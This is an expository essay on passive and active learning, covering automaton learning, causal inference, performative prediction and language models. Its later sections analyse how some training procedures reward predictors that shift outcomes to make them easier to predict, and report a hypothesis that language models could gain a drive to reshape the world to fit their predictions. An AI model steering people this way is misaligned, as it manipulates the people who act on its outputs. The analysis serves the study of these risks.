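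These are worst-case results, and some logs make the task easy. Hosseinkhani and Leucker (2025), in *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning*, describe helpful data roughly as sequences that lead to each state and sequences that distinguish the states. Polynomial-time methods can find the smallest machine from such data. An active learner can collect these sequences itself, while a passive learner depends on its log already containing them.

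A missing sequence can make even a small machine hard to learn. Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer (2017), in *Human in the Loop*, tried to recover a small Mealy machine from 1,000 recorded sequences. Their program starts with a tree that has a path for every sequence, then merges states that seem to behave alike. It merged too many and produced the wrong machine. Two merges had an evidence score of zero, meaning that nothing in the log contradicted them but little supported them. When the researchers required a score of at least 10, the program recovered the correct machine. An active learner could instead have tested whether the two states in each doubtful merge behaved alike.

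### Learning by asking questions

Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite-state machine in polynomial time using two kinds of question. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines both for an unknown set of sequences. A *membership question* asks whether a particular sequence is in the set, which for a machine means whether it outputs "yes" after that sequence. An *equivalence question* asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the proposed and real machines differ.

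A learner might be given a lamp with one button. The lamp is off at first, and each press switches it on or off. At each step the learner can press the button or wait, and it can reset the lamp before each new sequence of inputs. It keeps a table of these sequences in two parts. The upper part contains one sequence for each state found so far, and the lower part contains those sequences extended by one more input.

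1. The upper part starts with the empty sequence, after which the lamp is off. The learner tests the two extensions. The lamp is off after "wait" and on after "press".
2. The result for "press" matches nothing in the upper part, so this sequence must lead to a new state. The learner moves it to the upper part.
3. The learner tests the extensions of "press". The lamp is on after "press, wait" and off after "press, press". Every sequence in the lower part now matches one in the upper part.
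4. The learner builds a machine with one state for each upper sequence, and uses the matches to fill in the transitions. "Press, press" matches the empty sequence, for example, so a press in the second state leads back to the first.
5. The learner asks whether this machine is correct, and the answer is yes.

| Part of the table | Sequence | Lamp at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Empty | Off |
| Upper | Press | On |
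| Lower | Wait | Off |
| Lower | Press, wait | On |
| Lower | Press, press | Off |

This took five membership questions and one equivalence question, and the learner never needed a counterexample. It does need one for the rule that switches permanently after two 1s in a row. We write "no" for the output before the switch and "yes" for the output after it. The empty sequence, 0 and 1 all give "no", so the learner first proposes a one-state machine that always gives "no". In reply, it receives the counterexample 11.

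The learner adds 1 and 11 to the upper part. The empty sequence and 1 both give "no", so they seem to lead to the same state. But when a 1 is added to each, the empty sequence gives "no" and 1 gives "yes". The learner therefore adds a column that shows the output after one more 1.

| Part of the table | Sequence | Output | Output after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Empty | No | No |
| Upper | 1 | No | Yes |
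| Upper | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower | 0 | No | No |
| Lower | 10 | No | No |
| Lower | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower | 111 | Yes | Yes |

The three upper rows now differ, and every lower row matches one of them. The resulting machine has three states and is correct. The learner has used 11 membership questions and two equivalence questions.

The number of questions stays manageable because two sequences with different rows can't lead to the same state. If the real machine has $m$ states, the table therefore never contains more than $m$ different rows, and each counterexample adds at least one. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a version that finds the useful part of a counterexample by repeated halving. With $k$ possible inputs and counterexamples of at most $n$ symbols, it needs at most $m$ equivalence questions and about

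$$m \log_2 n + m^2(1+k)$$

membership questions. A machine with 100 states and two inputs would take at most 100 equivalence questions and about 31,000 membership questions, if no counterexample had more than 1,000 symbols.

### Combination locks

A learner that can ask only membership questions may need far more questions than one that can also ask equivalence questions. Consider a lock that opens only after one secret sequence of 20 bits, which is a machine with 22 states. With membership questions alone, the learner may need $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ of them, because this lock, like the one with 1,024 combinations, doesn't indicate how close a guess is. If the lock clicked after each correct bit, the learner could find the combination in at most 20 attempts. A learner that can also ask equivalence questions can propose a lock that never opens. The only counterexample is the secret sequence,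 so the answer must reveal it. Angluin shows that equivalence questions answered only "yes" or "no", without a counterexample, don't help in the worst case.

In practice there is usually nobody who knows whether the proposed machine is right. Angluin describes a substitute, which is to test the machine on random sequences and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. To replace the $i$-th equivalence question, the learner needs about

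$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final machine is then wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sequences from the same random source. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first proposal needs 369 tests. If the tests are random sequences of 20 bits, the learner will almost certainly accept the lock that never opens. That machine is wrong about only one sequence in a million, so it easily meets the standard, but it is useless to someone who wants to open the lock.

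Choosing inputs still gives an advantage under this weaker standard. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) cites a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that any efficient method for predicting all finite-state machines from random examples alone would also break certain codes based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The result applies whatever form the learner's predictions take, so the difficulty doesn't come from requiring a small machine. If the learner can also ask membership questions, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time. So as long as those codes are secure, the ability to experiment turns an infeasible task into a feasible one.

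Hosseinkhani and Leucker list several practical drawbacks of active methods. These methods may need a great many interactions with the system, and checking equivalence at random can take many tests. Many investigators don't have that kind of access but may already have plenty of logs, which can at least fill in part of the table before the learner starts asking questions.

A learner sometimes can't reset the machine either. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) studies a learner that takes a single continuous walk through the machine and gets no counterexamples. The *cover time* is the number of steps after which a random walk from any starting state has visited every state with probability at least one half. The paper's method learns the machine in time polynomial in the cover time, which is small for a maze whose corridors all run both ways but very large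 for a combination lock.

The learner uses a *homing sequence* in place of a reset. This is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. If the learner gets the same outputs twice, it knows the machine reached the same state both times. The learner must know an upper limit on the cover time beforehand, because otherwise it can't tell a lock it hasn't opened from a machine with one state.

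### Machines that are easy to learn passively

A passive learner can sometimes learn a finite-state machine. Freund and colleagues studied a learner that watches a machine respond to random inputs and predicts each output before seeing it. An adversary may choose how the inputs move the machine between states, but a coin toss decides the output of each state. For all but a small fraction of the possible assignments of outputs to states, the learner's expected number of errors over an endless sequence is at most a fixed power of the number of states, although this bound can be large.

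The method works because random outputs make states easy to recognize. Two states can have the same output, but they are unlikely to give the same outputs after every short series of further inputs. In a combination lock, by contrast, all states but one have the same output. Coin tosses would almost never assign outputs this way to a lock with many states.

Freund and colleagues describe both of their algorithms as passive. But in the first, the learner can output "don't know", which resets the machine to its starting state. This changes what the learner sees next, so the learner is active by the formal definition, even though it can't choose the inputs. The first algorithm never predicts wrongly, and it outputs "don't know" only a limited number of times on average. The second has no reset, so it is passive, but it sometimes predicts wrongly.

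The difficulty of passive learning depends on what the learner gets to see. In a related problem, the machine's connections and outputs are both random, and the learner studies random input sequences, normally seeing only the final output of each. Fish and Reyzin (2017) reported in *Open Problem* that nobody had found a method faster than brute force or proved that no such method exists.

### Telling causes from effects

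Computing power isn't the only obstacle for a passive learner, because two hypotheses may predict exactly the same observations.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two bits that are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. Either a coin toss sets $X$ and $Y$ copies it with occasional errors, or it is the other way round. In both cases the pairs 00 and 11 each occur 45% of the time, and 01 and 10 each occur 5% of the time. But if an experimenter sets $X$ to 1, then $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9 if $X$ is the cause and 0.5 if $Y$ is. If we run 20 such trials and decide that $X$ is the cause when $Y$ is 1 at least 15 times, we will be wrong about 1% of the time if $X$ is the cause and about 2% of the time if $Y$ is.

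A third possibility is that a hidden bit influences both. Setting $X$ would then have no effect on $Y$, but the same would be true if $Y$ caused $X$, so the experimenter also has to set $Y$ and watch $X$. If neither bit responds to the other, the hidden bit explains their agreement.

Observation alone can sometimes give information about the direction of causes. For example, suppose a bell rings when someone presses either of two buttons, and the record shows that presses of each button are correlated with the bell but not with presses of the other button. If the bell prompted people to press the buttons, we would expect the presses to be correlated with each other too, so the record counts against that explanation. But observations are generally not enough to identify the network of causes, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents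 and language models*.

An experiment can do harm, and in an environment with traps the harm may be permanent. Safra and Tennenholtz's *On Planning while Learning* describes a case in which the agent can avoid this danger. The agent knows that it is in one of two environments, and the only action that reaches its goal in the first makes the goal unreachable in the second. Another action has visibly different results in the two environments, and a further action undoes it. The agent can therefore run the test, reverse it and choose the right route. The paper shows that for a large class of such problems, a plan of this kind has a short description and is easy to check, but finding one appears intractable.

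### The kitten carousel

Psychologists have also studied whether animals need to act to learn from what they see. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other rode in a gondola at the opposite end, which moved the same way as the first kitten. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first could change its view by walking.

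The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The riders did not stretch out their paws, and they stepped onto either side of the cliff. After about two days of moving freely in the light, the riders behaved normally.

The experiment is good evidence that similar visual input need not lead to the same behaviour, but it doesn't show exactly what the riders lacked. They could still move their heads, so they had some control over what they saw. Both tests also required them to use vision to guide their movements, so they may have seen depth without knowing how to respond to it. The riders may also have paid less attention, since nothing they saw required them to act. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that didn't walk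 but watched moving toys could also learn to avoid the cliff.

### Learning to experiment from records

A passive learner can learn how to experiment if its records contain somebody else's experiments. In the example with two bits, a reader can identify the cause from a report that somebody else set $X$ by tossing a coin and then looked at $Y$.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a computer program could learn a general method of experimenting in this way. Each trial had five variables, A to E, and a new network of causes between them. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The learning program saw only recordings of the expert and was trained to assign higher probability to the expert's actions.

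In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The program then acted for itself in networks where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. Further tests showed that the program needed to intervene in the new network, not just observe it.

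A second version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered. The program learned to experiment on only those five, even when the signal marked a combination that had never appeared in the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word of text. The task was to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples in which only two of these features were ever the answer, then had to solve a case where the answer was the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not when they showed only the actions and results.

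The networks were small and had no loops, and few experiments were possible. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They expected systems that also had active training to develop more reliable strategies.

Imitation can also fail if the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. Suppose a light shows the expert which of two levers will give a reward, but the light doesn't appear in the recordings. The expert always pulls the right lever. An imitator can't see the light, so it pulls each lever half the time. It then predicts a reward, because the expert always got one, but it is right only half the time. Pedro Ortega and colleagues, whose work Lampinen and colleagues discuss, concluded that expert demonstrations alone are not generally enough to train a system to imitate the expert when it acts for itself. The expert in the five-variable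 task had no such private knowledge. It found the causes through the experiments in the recordings, and the program could repeat them.

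## Predictors that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast that a bank will fail may well affect what happens. When people act on a forecast about themselves, the forecaster is active, even if its designers built it only to predict and tested it on old records as though it were passive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

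Credit scoring is one of their examples. A bank charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant would default with probability 0.1 at the normal rate and 0.2 at the high rate. If the bank predicts 0.2 and charges the high rate, its records will match the prediction. Its records would also match if it predicted 0.1 and charged the normal rate, but the applicant would be half as likely to default.

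Traffic predictions often turn out wrong because drivers act on them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts drivers, who jam the recommended route, with website users, who click on whatever the site ranks highly.

A prediction can also change the data it is based on without changing the outcome. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, but these changes did not affect whether they would default.

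### Republishing the observed rate

Suppose a publisher owns newspapers in hundreds of similar towns. Each month, they all print the same probability $p$ that the local shops will run out of flour. Readers stock up if the forecast is high, so the probability of a shortage is

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

If the newspapers print 0.9, shortages occur in 74% of the towns. The publisher sees that 0.9 was too high and prints 0.74 the next month, but fewer readers now stock up, and the rate falls to 0.644. Printing 0.644 then gives 0.586. The forecasts approach 0.5 because $f(p) - 0.5 = 0.6(p - 0.5)$, so each month's distance from 0.5 is 60% of the previous month's. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, since it is the only solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$.

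Perdomo and colleagues study a general version of this procedure, which they call *repeated risk minimization*. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after someone puts that model to use, and $\ell$ for the loss. Each round of retraining chooses the model that does best on the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

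A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. With squared error, the best forecast for a fixed rate is the rate itself, so the publisher is retraining in this sense, and 0.5 is the stable forecast.

Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find the stable forecast if the shortage rate is a fixed linear function of the forecast. The printed forecast fell by 0.16 and then by 0.096, so the slope is $0.096/0.16 = 0.6$. The shortage rate for a forecast of zero is therefore $0.74 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, and the stable forecast is $0.2/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$.

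### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error of a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which the flour example meets with $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails.

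Retraining may still settle without the guarantee, but where it settles can depend on where it starts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it prints the probability $p$, the true probability becomes

$$p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

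There are three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Near 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, which is too steep for the theorem to apply. If a newspaper starts at 0.5 and keeps republishing the observed rate, its next forecast is 0.476 and later ones fall towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, its next forecast is 0.718 and later ones rise towards 0.9.

If the influence is strong enough, the predictions can grow without limit. Suppose people would watch a video for ten minutes if a website didn't promote it, and each predicted minute leads the website to promote it more, which adds 1.5 minutes of watching. Starting from a prediction of 10 minutes, repeated retraining gives 25, 47.5, 81.25 and so on. Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is half the observed time, and the predictions settle at 20 minutes, although people then watch for 40. For a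 video that people would watch for two minutes without promotion, the predictions would settle at four. The predictions are too low, but they rank the two videos correctly.

In other cases, no single forecast is stable. We can adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues to a navigation app that forecasts the chance of a jam on a road. If the forecast is one half or more, every driver avoids the road and there is no jam. Otherwise, they all take it and it jams. An app that retrains only on the latest day will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

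The app does better if it forecasts the average of all past days. If it starts at 1, it then forecasts 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. This fits a theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) about any learner whose average regret falls to zero. Regret is how much worse the learner does than the best fixed model on the same data. Picking at random among all the models such a learner has used so far gives a mixture that is nearly stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done much better on the data the mixture produced.

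The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even when a small change in the prediction causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can then make a large difference to a student's real chance. But a stable mixture isn't necessarily informative. The navigation app ends up forecasting about a 50% chance of a jam every day, although on any given day the road is either certain to jam or certain not to.

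### Why the lowest error can favour an inaccurate forecast

In the flour example, retraining leads the publisher to the forecast with the highest expected error. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if there is a shortage and $p^2$ if there isn't, so its expected value is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2.$$

The expected error is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.2 at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. To see why, we can rewrite it as $f(1-f) + (f-p)^2$. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

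| Forecast | Probability of a shortage | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A publisher who prints 1 overstates the probability of a shortage by 0.2, but also makes shortages more common and therefore easier to predict. The benefit of easier prediction outweighs the error.

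Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces. They prove that the stable and optimal models are close together if the influence is weak. For a single forecast with squared error, the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. In the flour example, this limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example in which methods that seek a stable model find the model with the highest loss, when the sensitivity is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. For squared error, this range is 0.5 to 1, which includes the flour example.

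The newspaper's expected error is 0.09 for an accurate forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that probably spares the bank. The expected error is lowest at $p = 1$, where it is 0.054. A newspaper that minimized its expected error would therefore announce that a run was certain, and the probability of a run would then be about 0.95.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem. With logarithmic loss, the best forecasts in the flour example are about 0.84 and 0.16, and a forecast of 0.84 makes the probability of a shortage about 0.70. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both *strictly proper scoring rules*: a forecaster with no influence on the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. In the model of *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), no such rule makes the honest report even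 a local optimum, unless that report is 0.5. If we weaken the response in the flour example to $0.3 + 0.4p$, a forecast of 0.5 gives the lowest expected squared error. With $0.2 + 0.4p$, however, the accurate forecast is 1/3, but a forecast of zero gives the lowest expected squared error.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when an event has two outcomes and the prediction has limited influence on it, some scoring rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to an accurate one. These rules are impractical because they have to penalize an error of the same size vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an accurate one in every case.

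### Which procedure seeks which forecast

Suppose the publisher prints a forecast of 0.6, which makes the shortage rate 0.56. If we treat that rate as fixed, the slope of the expected error is $2(0.6 - 0.56) = 0.08$, so lowering the forecast reduces the error. If we instead allow for the readers' response, the slope is $0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = -0.04$, so raising the forecast reduces the error. Following the first calculation moves the forecast towards 0.5, and following the second moves it towards 1.

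Retraining uses the first calculation because it compares all models on the same data. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss on the latest data, uses it too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also ends up close to an accurate forecast if each trader has little influence on the price.

A procedure that puts different forecasts to use and compares the resulting errors favors forecasts that lower their error by influencing outcomes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that *population-based training* can do this. The method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. If each learner wrote the forecasts for its own group of towns, those that printed values near 0 or 1 would have the lowest errors, and the method would copy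 them even if nobody had programmed them to influence readers. If the method scored all the learners on the same towns, extreme forecasts would not have this advantage.

Both kinds of procedure can have low regret, depending on how regret is defined. Oesterheld and colleagues compare forecasts on the outcomes that occurred, and in their setting low regret means accurate forecasts. They contrast this with work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which low regret leads to the performatively optimal forecast. The bounds for passive predictors use the first kind of comparison, so they don't measure how well another forecast would have done if it had been published. For example, a forecast of zero has an expected error of 0.5 on the records that follow a forecast of 0.5, but its error would be 0.2 if the newspapers printed zero.

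Oesterheld and colleagues also mention asking for predictions about a world that the forecast can't influence. The publisher could keep the forecast secret in some towns and score it only there. This removes the incentive to influence readers, but the forecast may mislead people if newspapers print it elsewhere. If shortages occur in 30% of the towns without a forecast, printing 0.3 in the others raises the rate there to 38%.

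### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

A predictor can also misinterpret its own past outputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this error in a program that learns to predict an expert and then acts by following its own predictions. The imitator that couldn't see the expert's light made this mistake when it expected a reward from a lever it had chosen at random.

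One of their examples has five levers. The best lever gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The program is given these figures but not which lever is best, so it starts by assigning each lever a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

Suppose the program pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it counts the pull as evidence that lever 3 is the best, because the expert would probably have chosen the best lever. The weight for lever 3 is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.03$, and the weight for each of the others is $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.015$. After rescaling, the program's probability that lever 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to $0.03/0.09$, or about 0.33, even though the lever failed.

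The program chose a lever without knowing which was best, so the missing reward is evidence about that but the choice is not. Without the factors 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.05 for lever 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, and the belief that lever 3 is best falls to 0.077. After a second failure on lever 3, the mistaken calculation gives 0.5 and the correct one gives 0.027.

In general, let $h$ be a hypothesis about the hidden facts, $a$ the program's action and $o$ the observation that follows. The two calculations are

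$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(o \mid h, a),$$
$$P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(h)\,P(o \mid h, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the program set the action itself, so $P(a \mid h)$, which describes how the expert chooses, drops out.

Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 pulls for each calculation, in which lever 1 was the best. When the program treated its choices as evidence, it settled on lever 1 in one run, but kept mostly to lever 3 in another and to lever 2 in the third. When it treated them as choices, it was pulling mainly lever 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs can only illustrate the difference, but the calculation above shows why a program that mistakes its choices for evidence tends to repeat them.

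The error disappears if the program knows everything that influenced the expert's choices, and it is small if the observations soon reveal the missing facts. Otherwise, more recordings don't fix it, because they show what the expert did after its own choices, not what it would do after the program's. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the program make its own choices during training while an expert indicates the choice it would have made at each step.

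### Language models

A language model is passive while it trains on a fixed collection of text. When it writes, it reads each of its own words back before choosing the next. Whether this makes it active depends on whether we count the growing text as an input or as part of its memory, like Otto's notebook. But in a conversation it is clearly active, because the user's reply depends on what it wrote.

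In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued that language models already act on the world, because people publish their text, carry out their plans and pick up ideas from them, and other programs use their output. The models mostly lacked a fast way to perceive the results. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasts this with moving a hand, which immediately changes what a person sees.

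Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop would give models a drive to change the world to match their predictions. The flour example suggests that this depends on how the models learn. Training on collected text compares possible models on the same text, so it doesn't directly favour a model that makes future text easier to predict. Selecting models by their prediction errors after release could favour such a model.

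Many language models now run programs and read the results. If a model changes code, runs a test and reads that the test failed, that observation depends on its action and arrives within seconds. This lets the model experiment and correct its mistakes. But it may also treat its own earlier guess about the fault as though someone who knew the code had written it. A clear test result limits the damage, for the same reason that informative observations do in the analysis by Ortega and colleagues.

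The slower loop runs through later training. Hardt considers a model that is repeatedly retrained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from its latest version. If 10% of the mixture is fresh, the model's difference from the human text shrinks by 10% each round, and after 22 rounds it is about a tenth of its original size. If the developers also keep all the earlier text, and the first collection is as large as each later batch, the same reduction takes about 15 billion rounds. With no fresh text, the model doesn't change. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Hardt cites other work in which models that trained repeatedly on generated text got worse.

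### How outputs return

Before treating a predictor as passive, one should trace where its outputs go, including any slow routes back to its inputs.

- Do people or other programs read the output and act on it? This is how forecasts affect bank runs, traffic and shortages. Withholding the forecast in some places at random shows whether it makes a difference.
- Does the output enter a record that the system will read later? A bank's risk score may stay in an applicant's file and look like independent evidence at the next application. The record should show which entries came from the system.
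- Will a later version train on data that this one influenced? The influence may consist of missing data, since a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. It helps to keep some data that the system couldn't have affected.
- Does the output have a physical effect that reaches the sensors? A program that predicts the temperature of a room is active if a high prediction switches on a fan there, even if nobody ever reads the prediction.
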